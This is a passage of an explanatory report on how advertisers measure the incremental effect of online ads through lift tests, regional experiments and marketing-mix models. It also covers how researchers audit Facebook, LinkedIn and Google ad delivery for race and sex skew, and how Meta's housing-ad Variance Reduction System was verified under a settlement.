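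The researchers tried two methods. *Stratified propensity score matching* sorts people into 100 bands by their predicted chance of seeing the ad, then compares those who saw it with those who did not within each band. *Double machine learning* trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then checks whether people who saw the ad bought more than predicted. The predictions for each person come from models trained on other people's data, so the models cannot have memorised the answers.

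The study groups outcomes by how close they are to a sale, which marketers picture as a funnel. These are the median lifts among people who saw the ads:

| Stage of the funnel | Experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (such as viewing a product page) | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle (such as adding to a basket) | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Lower (such as a purchase) | 5% | 24% | 64% |

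As with attribution, dividing all of these estimates by the same number would not correct them. In the 2022 draft, the median gap between the double machine learning estimate and the experimental result was 115 percentage points at the top of the funnel and 57 at the bottom, and some estimates were too low. Both methods did worse on ads shown to people who had already dealt with the advertiser, who are the most likely to buy without seeing an ad.

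Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook does not store everything that influenced each auction, so an analyst cannot reconstruct why one person saw the ad and a similar person did not. They suspect nobody else would do better, since few advertisers or measurement firms have data as detailed as theirs. If so, an advertiser who hires an independent firm to estimate lift without a holdout may still get an estimate that is several times too high.

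Meta supplied the data for this study. Moakler worked there and owned its stock, and the two academics took part-time jobs at Facebook, three hours a week, to get access. Meta also had something to gain, because the findings favour its own free lift tests over the estimates that outside firms sell. But the median purchase lift was 5 per cent, a figure Meta would be unlikely to choose if it wanted to make its ads look good. According to the draft, about 40 per cent of the lower-funnel lifts were statistically indistinguishable from zero, despite the size of the experiments. Every advertiser in the sample had chosen to run a large experiment, so results may differ for other advertisers.

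Platforms show lift from randomized holdouts and modelled lift on the same screen, which makes them easy to confuse. Rijo (2026), in *Facebook's own tests show standard ad measurement often off by 3x*, describes an essay by Karan Dhir, who leads work on marketing measurement at the drug company Genentech. Dhir would count a lift figure as evidence only if it came from a randomized holdout, and treats modelled lift as "telemetry", useful for watching a campaign but not for proving that it worked.

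In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, revised April 2026), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer use past experiments to predict the results of campaigns that had no holdout group. They trained a model on 2,226 Meta experiments, using facts about each campaign such as its budget, click rate and number of sales that followed a click. On campaigns outside the training data, the model's predictions accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar, compared with 19 per cent for counts of purchases within seven days of a last click.

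The model's advantage over the last-click count looks smaller when an advertiser only has to decide whether a campaign was worth the money. The model's answer differed from the experiment's in 8 to 12 per cent of campaigns, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for the last-click count. The model also needs many experiments to train on. It explained 37 per cent of the variation when trained on 50 experiments, and 72 per cent for advertisers outside the training data when trained on the full set. It did much worse on travel companies when the training data contained none.

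Only a platform has thousands of experiments to train on, so an advertiser cannot rebuild the model to check it. Gordon and colleagues report that Amazon already uses a version of the model, and that Meta's "incremental attribution" setting relies on similar methods that Meta developed separately. The incremental purchases reported under that setting are predictions based largely on other advertisers' experiments. Moakler still works at Meta, and the other two authors now hold part-time posts at Amazon as well as their university jobs.

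### When the platform runs the test

Meta's lift test is well designed. When someone in the holdout opens the app, Meta includes the shop's ad in the auction as usual. If the shop wins, Meta shows the runner-up's ad instead, which the person would have seen if the shop had not been advertising. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain why this is better than the older practice of showing the holdout a charity appeal. The platform would pick suitable people for the appeal, as it does for any ad, and they might differ from the people it picks for the shop's ad. Meta charges nothing for the test and bears the small difference between what the winner and the runner-up would have paid.

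The shop takes almost all of this on trust. Meta assigns people to the groups, withholds the ads, counts the purchases and calculates the lift. The shop has its own orders, but it does not know which customers were in the holdout, so it cannot recalculate the lift.

The best evidence that Meta assigns people fairly comes from a team of mostly Meta employees. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) compared the groups in each of 3,204 lift tests from the spring of 2025. They used 86 traits, 72 of which are numbers that Meta's ad-ranking software uses to describe a user. About 5 per cent of the differences were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce. Only 0.16 per cent were larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a difference that matters. Outsiders could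 not have made this check, because Meta shows advertisers only the age and sex of the people in their tests.

Even when an experiment assigns users fairly, the platform can report the results incorrectly. According to a footnote in the 2022 draft of *Close Enough*, Facebook disclosed in November 2020 that a bug in its testing system had given advertisers wrong conversion figures for about a year. The bug did not affect the researchers' data because they had taken it from an earlier point in Facebook's pipeline, which advertisers could not access.

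A lift test can also miss sales. Meta counts purchases mainly through the Pixel on the advertiser's website, but some people who see an ad on Instagram buy the product from Amazon or in a department store. Konitzer (2026), in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, points out that randomization cannot correct for purchases the platform never observes. If 200 of the shop's 500 incremental purchases happened on another company's site, even a flawless lift test would count only 300.

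### Why an A/B test may not compare two ads

Platforms also offer an *A/B test*, which compares ads with each other and usually has no holdout. The platform randomly decides which ad each person is eligible to see. It then chooses which eligible people to show each ad to, as in an ordinary campaign, and it may choose different kinds of people for each ad. Researchers call this *divergent delivery*.

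Braun and Schwartz use the example of a landscaper testing an ad about beautiful gardens against an ad about saving water. Suppose 5 per cent of nature lovers respond to the beauty ad and 4 per cent to the water ad, while 2 per cent of other people respond to the beauty ad and 1 per cent to the water ad. The beauty ad does better with both groups. But if the platform shows the beauty ad to 200 nature lovers and 800 other people, it gets 10 + 16 = 26 responses, and if it shows the water ad to 800 nature lovers and 200 other people, that ad gets 32 + 2 = 34. The landscaper then picks the water ad, even though it is the weaker one.

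Braun and Schwartz encountered this problem in 2018, when they tested 14 Facebook recruitment ads with the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2 per cent of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4 per cent of those who saw ads for patrol officers. This gap is modest, and the researchers could have corrected for sex if nothing else had differed. They were more concerned about the traits that Facebook uses to choose an audience but does not report. Each ad had its own holdout, but this did not solve the problem. A holdout gives a valid lift for the audience the platform chose for that ad, so comparing lifts between ads still means comparing different audiences.

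Burtch and colleagues confirm that this is common. In 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, 22 per cent of the differences between audiences exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation. They do not regard this as a fault, because an advertiser choosing between two ads for Meta wants to know how each will do with the audience Meta would find for it. That is reasonable for a shop that will run the winning ad on Meta, but such a test would not have helped Detroit, which also wanted to know which message to put on posters and flyers. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), Braun and Schwartz object mainly to people presenting results from these tests as if they came from balanced experiments.

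An advertiser can reduce the imbalance by giving both ads the same audience, budget and position on the page, showing each person the ad about once, and asking Meta to reach as many people as possible instead of looking for likely buyers. Only three of the 181,890 tests came close enough to these settings for Burtch and colleagues to use. They found another 17 by searching two years of records, and saw no clear imbalance in any of the 20. Few advertisers are likely to choose these settings, because they are paying Meta to look for likely buyers.

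Even a balanced A/B test counts only the purchases that Meta credits to each ad, so it can favour an ad that reaches people who would have bought anyway.

### Regional tests

An advertiser can run most of the experiment itself by randomizing places instead of people. *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The advertiser divides the country into regions, such as television markets, randomly assigns them to two groups, and checks that sales in the two groups have been moving in parallel. It then cuts its ads in one group, often to nothing, and leaves them running in the other. Afterwards it restores the ads and keeps tracking sales for a while, because advertising can affect sales after it stops.

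*Optimized Supergeo Design* (2025) gives the formula for the result:

**incremental return on ad spend = difference in revenue ÷ difference in ad spending**

Suppose the shop switches off its ads in half of its regions, which saves $50,000. If sales in those regions are $450,000 instead of an estimated $500,000, based on the other regions, the incremental return is $50,000 in lost sales divided by $50,000 in saved ad spending, or 1.

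The shop reads the revenue from its own accounts, so it doesn't need the platform's code, attribution rule or record of who saw which ads. If it knows where its customers live, it can also include sales in physical shops or on other companies' websites. The platform still has to keep the ads out of the chosen regions, but the shop can check for ads there itself.

The drawback of this independence is that there are far fewer things to randomize. A lift test can randomize millions of people, while a country may have only a few hundred usable regions. No other American region closely resembles New York, and a local heatwave or a rival's new store can distort the comparison. Much of the research on regional tests, including *Optimized Supergeo Design*, is about grouping unlike regions into sets that balance each other.

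Repeating the tests makes the estimates more precise. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (2026) uses 24 regional tests by two unnamed advertisers, who each switched off one advertising channel at a time for 5 to 12 weeks. When the tests of each channel were pooled, the standard error was between 5 and 19 per cent of the estimated return, compared with 43 per cent for the shop's lift test. But for each of the 24 tests, the advertiser had to go without those ads in part of the country for weeks.

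*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments on ads eBay bought beside search results. The ads had no measurable short-term benefit when people searched for eBay by name. Ads on other searches did influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers whose purchases the ads did not affect, and Blake and colleagues calculate that the average return was negative.

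### Marketing-mix models

Advertisers who cannot run enough experiments often use a *marketing-mix model*, a statistical model that estimates how much each advertising channel contributed to past sales, usually week by week. It allows for ads that take time to work and for diminishing returns on extra spending. Because it uses total sales, it includes purchases that no platform could match to an ad, and it needs no personal data.

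A weakness of estimating the effect of ads from past spending and sales is that advertisers do not set their budgets at random. An ice-cream maker who spends more on ads every June will see advertising and sales rise together, whether or not the ads work. *A Synthetic Benchmark Dataset with Endogenous Marketing Spend* (2026) provides artificial data in which spending rises shortly before promotions, so that researchers can see which models give wrong estimates when spending is timed this way.

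A model can also describe past sales well and still give the wrong return. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* applies several plausible models to three years of weekly figures from its two advertisers. The models fit the sales about equally well but give different returns. The advertiser therefore cannot choose between them on fit alone, and the paper uses the regional tests to check them. A marketing-mix model is most useful for extending experimental results to channels and periods that the experiments did not cover.

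Konitzer compares attribution, marketing-mix models and experiments in a setting where people see an ad on one platform and buy from a marketplace. Konitzer derives a formula for the share of the ad's true return that attribution will show:

**share shown = 1 − τ(1 − φ)**

Here τ is the share of the resulting purchases that happen on the marketplace, and φ is the share of those that the first platform traces. If half of the purchases happen on the marketplace and the platform traces a tenth of those, attribution shows 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 per cent of the true return. Konitzer also proves that an advertiser who sets budgets by this figure will spend too little on the first platform, and that a randomized experiment avoids the error if it counts sales wherever they occur.

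These results depend heavily on the model leaving out people who would have bought anyway but whose purchases the platform credits to the ad. Most of the credited users in TikTok's data were such people. The formula therefore shows how attribution can undercount, but not whether it does so on balance for any real advertiser.

Konitzer adds a simulation in which ads cause 15 extra purchases per 1,000 people. The experiment estimates 15.4, the marketing-mix model 9.7 and attribution 5.5. The marketing-mix model errs because it credits the marketplace's own ads with sales they did not cause. Konitzer generated the simulated shoppers from the same assumptions as the formula, so the simulation illustrates the argument but does not test it.

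The paper's practical suggestion is less developed. Konitzer works at GrowthLoop, a marketing software company that already sets aside a random holdout from each audience a client advertises to. Konitzer proposes training a model on the results to predict how much an ad would change each person's purchases, including in audiences with no holdout. The paper does not test this model on real customers. The model would also be of limited use for finding new customers, because an advertiser needs a list of people before it can assign them to groups.

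## Testing delivery from outside with paired ads

The experiments described so far show an advertiser whether its ads were worth the money, but not whether delivery skews by race or sex. To check for skew, researchers have bought pairs of ads themselves, targeted both ads at the same audience and compared who saw each one. They want to measure divergent delivery, which is a nuisance in an A/B test.

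### How the test works

The auditor starts with two ads that differ in one respect, such as the employer offering a job. Everything else stays as similar as possible, including the wording, picture style and campaign goal. The auditor runs both ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. After a day or so, the platform's dashboard shows how many men and women each ad reached, and the auditor tests whether the share of women differs between the ads by more than chance would explain.

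A single ad is not enough to test delivery, because it can reach mostly men for reasons unrelated to its content. More men may be online that day, or rival advertisers may be bidding more for women. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran the same ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55 per cent men at very low budgets and less than 45 per cent men at high ones, probably because women cost more to reach. Two ads bought together compete for the same users against the same rival advertisers, so the auditor expects both audiences to contain about the same share of women, even if that share is not half.

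Suppose ad A reaches 5,000 people, 55 per cent of them women, and ad B reaches another 5,000, 48 per cent of them women. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

**z = (share A − share B) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n<sub>A</sub> + 1/n<sub>B</sub>))**

Here n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of people reached, and p is the share of women in the two audiences combined, which is 5,150 out of 10,000, or 0.515. The standard error is √(0.515 × 0.485 × 2/5,000), which is almost exactly one percentage point, so the seven-point gap is about seven standard errors. Auditors commonly call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one test in 20. With only 300 people per ad, the same gap would be 1.7 standard errors, and the auditor could not rule out chance.

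These figures count people, not impressions. To show why counting impressions can mislead, Imana and colleagues describe an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Impressions are split evenly between men and women, but 100 men and only one woman have heard of the opportunity. Counting impressions also exaggerates how certain the result is, because the formula treats every observation as independent. If the 5,000 in the example were impressions and each person had seen the ad five times, each percentage would be based on only 1,000 people. The gap would then be about three standard errors instead of seven.

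### Skewed delivery on Facebook

When Ali and colleagues developed this method, public debate was mostly about advertisers who deliberately excluded groups. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had sued Facebook over housing discrimination, alleging in part that its ad delivery system contributed to it. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" of this. The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads to test the claim.

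The researchers began with products stereotypically associated with one sex. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75 per cent men, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90 per cent women, although they had targeted neither ad by sex. The picture mattered far more than the headline or text. When they swapped the pictures of two running ads after six and a half hours, the sex ratios of the audiences reversed within an hour. Men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before, so their reactions could not explain the change.

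Ali and colleagues suspected that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures automatically. To test this, they made ten pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that viewers saw a blank white square but the image data remained in the file. When the team offered the ads to all American adults on Facebook, those with invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects reached audiences that were about 60 per cent men, compared with about 45 per cent for stereotypically female subjects. Viewers could not have responded to pictures they could not see, so automated classification is by far the most likely cause of the difference.

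Measuring race was harder, because Facebook reports viewers' sex and location but not their race. North Carolina publishes a voter register that includes both race and address. The team uploaded a list of white voters from one group of television markets, including Raleigh, and Black voters from another, including Charlotte, so a viewer in Raleigh was presumably white and a viewer in Charlotte presumably Black. About a tenth of deliveries went to places outside both groups, and the researchers could not assign a race to those viewers.

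The team then advertised eleven kinds of job to one audience, with five pictures for each job. Ads for lumber jobs reached more than 90 per cent men and more than 70 per cent white users, while ads for janitors reached more than 65 per cent women and more than 75 per cent Black users. For housing, the researchers ran each ad twice, swapping the locations of the Black and white voters so that local tastes would not be mistaken for racial differences. The share of Black users among those reached ranged from about 51 per cent for cheap houses for sale to more than 72 per cent for luxury rentals.

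Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe their own ads, not lumberjack job ads in general. They also distinguish skew from discrimination. Showing cosmetics ads mostly to women may reinforce a stereotype but is unlikely to break the law, whereas a similar skew in job ads might. At Facebook's request, they relabelled their charts to show that the racial shares were estimates, a fair change given how they had calculated them. They questioned Facebook's argument, in another lawsuit, that advertisers are "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads", because their own ads had gone to audiences they had not chosen.

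### The same job at two employers

A platform could still defend these results by arguing that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. American law lets employers take necessary qualifications into account when they advertise. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this defence by advertising similar jobs at companies that employ different shares of women. They paired driving for Domino's, where 98 per cent of drivers were men, with driving for Instacart, where more than half were women. They also paired software jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. If the system delivered ads based only on qualifications, both ads in a pair should have reached about the same share of women.

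The team ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, delivery was significantly skewed in the direction of the existing workforce in all nine comparisons. For the sales jobs, the gap was at least 11 standard errors. The team counted impressions, which can include repeat views by the same person, so these figures overstate the certainty of the result. Even if every viewer had seen the ad five times, though, the gap for the sales jobs would still be almost five standard errors.

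The researchers had set these ads to reach people likely to act, so Facebook might have blamed the skew on the advertiser's choice of goal. They ran the pairs again with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but for each kind of job at least two of the three runs still showed a significant skew. The advertiser's goal may make the skew worse, but it is not the only cause.

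On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and only barely. Nine tests at this threshold have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the result gives little reason to suspect LinkedIn, but it does not clear the company either. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so the team used the location method, with men from some counties and women from others. But LinkedIn also hides the location when a county has very few viewers, which removed 31 to 44 per cent of the impressions in one round.

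In that round, women accounted for 54 per cent of the remaining impressions for Instacart and 49 per cent for Domino's. With fewer than 500 usable impressions per ad, a gap had to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to count as significant. If LinkedIn had copied the existing workforce, the jeweller's ad should have had a larger share of women than the car dealer's, but its share was six points lower. The lack of a consistent direction suggests that the gaps were due to chance, but the test could easily have missed a modest skew.

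### For-profit and public colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the same idea to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, this time counting people. Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14 per cent at public ones. For-profit colleges have a history of marketing aggressively to minorities, and their students tend to earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective.

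Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters, and each ad ran for a day on Meta with a budget of $50. The first ads used neutral wording and a picture of the campus or a logo. The next were ads the colleges had run themselves, with a Black student's face for the for-profit college and a white student's for the public one. The table shows how much larger the Black share of viewers was for the for-profit college's ad than for the public college's. Each cell gives two results because the researchers repeated every test with the locations of Black and white voters swapped.

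| For-profit and public college | Neutral ads (points) | Colleges' own ads (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

Five of the six comparisons using neutral ads were significant, as were all six using the colleges' own ads. The neutral ads are better evidence about Meta, because the colleges' choice of faces contributed to the results for their own ads. The team also tested three for-profit colleges that the authorities had sued or fined over deceptive marketing. In two of the three pairs, the for-profit college's ad reached a significantly higher share of Black users than the public college's. The shares were 52 per cent for DeVry University's ad and 44 per cent for the public college's.

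Colleges are harder to match than delivery jobs. Two colleges may differ in reputation, and a prospective student may know graduates of one but not the other. The researchers reduced this problem by avoiding elite colleges and advertising to people who lived away from the campuses, but could not remove it. Their results show that Meta's system delivered ads for similar courses to audiences with different racial mixes, but not whether this was because of past enrolment, past advertising or familiarity with the colleges' names.

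### When the auditor must guess

Only a few American states publish voters' race. Elsewhere an auditor can estimate race from surname and address, as Meta does in its system for correcting skew in housing ads. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann checked such estimates against a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters. When they labelled each person with the race whose estimated probability was above one half, about half of those labelled Black were not Black, and 14 per cent of those labelled white were Black.

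These mistakes tend to hide skew. Suppose a platform targets equal numbers of Black and white people. It shows ad A to 8.7 per cent of the Black people and 11.3 per cent of the white people, and ad B to 10 per cent of both groups. With correct labels, Black people make up 43.5 per cent of those who see ad A and 50 per cent of those who see ad B, a gap of 6.5 points. With the error rates above, each label covers a mix of races, so people labelled Black make up nearly 48 per cent of those who see ad A, and the gap shrinks to just over two points. If each ad reached about 3,000 people, the measured gap would fall from five standard errors to about 1.7.

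Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, mistaken labels shrink a real skew but never create a false one. They also propose using the known error rates to correct the counts. The proof assumes that the platform's system responds to people's true race, or to behaviour closely linked to it. If the system responded to surnames and neighbourhoods themselves, the auditor's labelling errors might correlate with the platform's decisions, and the proof would not apply. Imana and colleagues tested the correction on simulated ads, where they knew the true skew, but not on a live platform.

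Missing labels cause a different problem. Google labels each user male, female or unknown. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examines a state agency's Google Search ads for a website that helps people start businesses. The agency wanted an even split between men and women, but over 31 weeks in 2024, men accounted for 55 per cent of impressions among users with a gender label in a campaign designed to get the most clicks. A campaign designed to get further action on the website showed no consistent skew.

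If a third of all impressions were unlabelled and men made up 55 per cent of the rest, the overall male share could be anywhere from 37 to 70 per cent. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several plausible mixes of men and women among the unknown users. Most mixes changed the estimate little, and a heavily male mix made the skew larger. Paired ads are less vulnerable to missing labels, which distort the comparison only if they affect the two ads differently. In the LinkedIn round described above, the unlabelled share differed by less than three percentage points within each pair.

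The agency's campaign was real, with a public purpose and months of data, but it had no second ad for comparison. Men clicked more often, which may be why a system optimising for clicks showed them the ads more, but Corpus and Koenecke could not establish the cause. They also divided the budget equally between ads aimed at men and ads aimed at women. This cut the male share to 52 per cent but raised the cost per impression and excluded users whose sex was not labelled. When they added those users back, impressions cost less than in the single-sex campaigns, but the male share was 54.7 per cent, close to the original share.

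### Watching the feed instead of buying ads

Researchers can also test the system by posing as users. In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) set up 56 automated TikTok accounts on phones costing from $80 to about $1,000 and recorded more than 80,000 videos in March and April 2026. About 30 per cent of the videos were ads. Accounts that liked or shared videos saw more ads, up to 37.6 per cent. The most expensive phone received the fewest ads, and the cheapest received the largest discounts.

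This method covers thousands of real advertisers' campaigns, whereas a paired-ad audit covers only the ads the auditor buys. It uses screenshots from the phone rather than TikTok's reports. It is also well suited to checking how minors are treated, because European law restricts the ads they can be shown. But it cannot separate the platform's choices from the advertisers'. TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone, so a difference between phones could come from targeting, delivery or both. An auditor who buys both ads controls the targeting and can rule it out as the cause.

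### What an outsider can establish

A paired-ad audit requires no permission and only the access any customer gets. The researchers publish their data, and others can repeat the work. Imana and colleagues report in the job-ad study that AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, confirmed the 2019 findings with European audiences. They later adapted the method to test Meta's correction system from outside by running the same ad with and without it.

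Time and money limit how much such audits can cover. The job-ad study took several months and close to $5,000 to compare three pairs of jobs. Researchers also choose pairs that they expect to reveal a skew. This is a sensible way to look for a fault, but it doesn't show how common the fault is among ordinary ads. A platform can also change its system the week after an audit, and researchers could only detect the effect by paying for another round of ads.

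The auditor also relies on the platform's own delivery reports, which makes the method less independent. The voter register supplies race, but Meta supplies the count of viewers in Raleigh and Charlotte, and the auditor has no other record to check that count against. This matters less when the audit finds a skew, since a platform has no obvious reason to invent figures that make it look bad. A finding of no skew is weaker evidence, because the platform's figures, a small sample or mistaken racial labels could each have hidden one. Imana and colleagues suggest that platforms release more detailed delivery figures with formal privacy protection, which would at least reduce the gaps in the data.

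An outsider can rarely discover why delivery is skewed. The test with transparent pictures was an exception, but it showed only that Facebook's software was classifying images, not how it used the result. For some legal purposes, the cause may not matter at first. Imana and colleagues point out in the education study that under the American doctrine of *disparate impact*, a significant difference in outcomes can support a claim of discrimination whatever its cause, and the platform must then justify the difference. The doctrine's application to advertising platforms is not settled, but Imana and colleagues write that the 2019 audit served as a starting point for the Justice Department's lawsuit against Meta.

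## A reviewer approved by settlement: Meta's housing ads

Meta built a system to settle the housing case against it. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, checked the system using data from Meta and found that it met its targets. Imana and colleagues tested it from outside by buying ads. They found that it reduced racial skew but also raised the cost of ads and showed them to fewer people.

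### The settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and charged the company with discrimination in March 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge, which would normally have required the Justice Department to sue within 30 days. The two sides agreed to suspend that deadline while they negotiated. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day, so no court tested the evidence. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denies any wrongdoing.

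The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists three allegations in the lawsuit. The first was that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by race, sex and other protected traits. The second was that it offered a tool that relied partly on those traits to find people resembling an advertiser's existing customers. The third was that its delivery algorithms also relied partly on those traits to choose who saw a housing ad.

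The first two were fairly simple to resolve. Meta promised to keep the limits on targeting from an earlier settlement with a housing charity, and it withdrew the lookalike tool from housing ads. It also paid $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case.

Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which would bring the audience that saw a housing ad closer to the audience the advertiser had targeted. It could not switch off delivery altogether, because some system has to choose who sees each ad. The parties had until the end of 2022 to agree on how well the new system had to work, or the settlement would lapse. After a short extension, they agreed on targets in January 2023, which kept Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

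### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system compares two ratios for each group of people. The *eligible ratio* is the benchmark. It starts from everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days:

**eligible ratio = ads of any kind shown to the group's members in 30 days ÷ ads of any kind shown to the whole eligible audience in 30 days**

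The *delivery ratio* describes what happened to the ad itself:

**delivery ratio = the ad's impressions shown to the group ÷ all of the ad's impressions**

The eligible ratio counts past impressions, so heavy users of Facebook and Instagram have more influence on it. Suppose a landlord targets 1,000 men and 1,000 women. If each woman saw 300 ads in the past month and each man saw 200, the eligible ratio for women is 300,000 ÷ 500,000, or 60 per cent. The system would then try to show women 60 per cent of the landlord's impressions, although they make up half of the people targeted.

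*Variance* is the gap between the two ratios, added up over all the groups and halved:

**variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

If the eligible ratios are 50 per cent men and 50 per cent women, and the ad's impressions go 40 per cent to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible ratios, not the usual statistical measure. Meta calculates it separately for sex and race, using four racial groups: African American, Hispanic, white and everyone else. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode.

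Once enough people have seen an ad, the system measures its variance and begins to adjust the landlord's bids. It does this with a multiplier in the auction formula:

**total value = advertiser bid × multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

Suppose the landlord bids $10, the estimated action rate is 2 per cent and the quality score is worth 3 cents. The ad's total value is 23 cents, and it loses to a rival ad worth 25 cents. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 27 cents and the landlord's ad wins. If it multiplies the bid by 0.8, the total falls to 19 cents. These multipliers are invented, because Meta does not tell advertisers what the system does to their bids.

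A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower each bid. It receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad, but not that person's sex or race. It can still shift the balance between groups because the summary reflects behaviour that differs between them on average. Meta (2023) acknowledged when it launched the system that such behaviour can also skew delivery in the first place.

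The settlement sets a minimum *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance must stay within a limit. In a joint letter to the judge, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta set out targets that rose in three stages. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 82.6 per cent had to have a sex variance of at most 10 per cent by April 2023, 87.2 per cent by August and 91.7 per cent by December. For estimated race, the figures were 72.2, 76.1 and 81.0 per cent. Separate targets applied to a stricter variance limit of 5 per cent, and to all ads with at least 300 impressions.

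### What Guidehouse checked

The settlement called for a reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness that had not worked for either side on the case. The reviewer had to disclose any other work for either side in the previous five years. If the department had objected to Guidehouse, it could have proposed its own candidate, and the judge would have chosen if the two sides could not agree. Meta had to provide the information needed to verify that it had met the targets, and the judge could also settle disputes about that information. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, updated in November 2025, shows no filings after January 2023, so no such dispute had reached the judge by that update.

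Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a file covering each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. The file listed the eligible audience's past impressions and the ad's own impressions, both broken down by sex and estimated race, along with the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variance for every ad, calculated the coverage, and compared the coverage with Meta's figure and the target.

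The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports. The table gives the final targets and the results from the third (1 March 2024) and fifth (30 October 2024), both by Guidehouse and titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

| Ads counted | Variance limit | Target coverage | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
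| | Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| | Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| | Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| | Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| | Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| | Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and its narrowest margin grew from 1.2 percentage points in late 2023 to 3.4 in mid-2024. Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, as expected when two parties apply the same formula to the same file. The match rules out an arithmetic mistake but cannot reveal an error in the impressions that Meta put in the file.

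The reviewer, Guidehouse, did a little more than Imana and colleagues suggest when they write that it "simply computes" variance and coverage. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it invented a population of users and ads and used it to test the steps that come before the final calculation, including how Meta draws samples. Meta estimates each eligible ratio from a sample, ideally of 6,000 people. Guidehouse found that the selection was consistent with random sampling.

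While following up the test results in the third review, Meta also found that its software had been returning samples that were too small. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, the only dates with usable records, about one sample in ten contained fewer than three-quarters of the people requested. Meta had designed the software to raise an alert if more than one request in a hundred fell that far short in a day. By mid-2024, at least 99.9 per cent of samples were large enough.

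Guidehouse concluded that the fault had not changed the verdict. It treated any sample of more than 385 people as adequate, because 385 people give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. This is a generous standard for a test whose stricter limit is 5 per cent, since an error that large could move an ad across the limit. With 6,000 people, the margin would be about 1.3 points. For the samples of 385 or fewer, Guidehouse estimated how much they could have inflated coverage and found that Meta had exceeded its targets by more than that.

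Guidehouse was also accommodating about race. Meta assigns a person to a racial group if the estimated probability that they belong to it is above one half. Guidehouse found that a different cut-off would change the measured coverage, but accepted this one as standard practice. Because mistaken labels tend to hide skew, the true coverage for race could be lower than the figures in the table.

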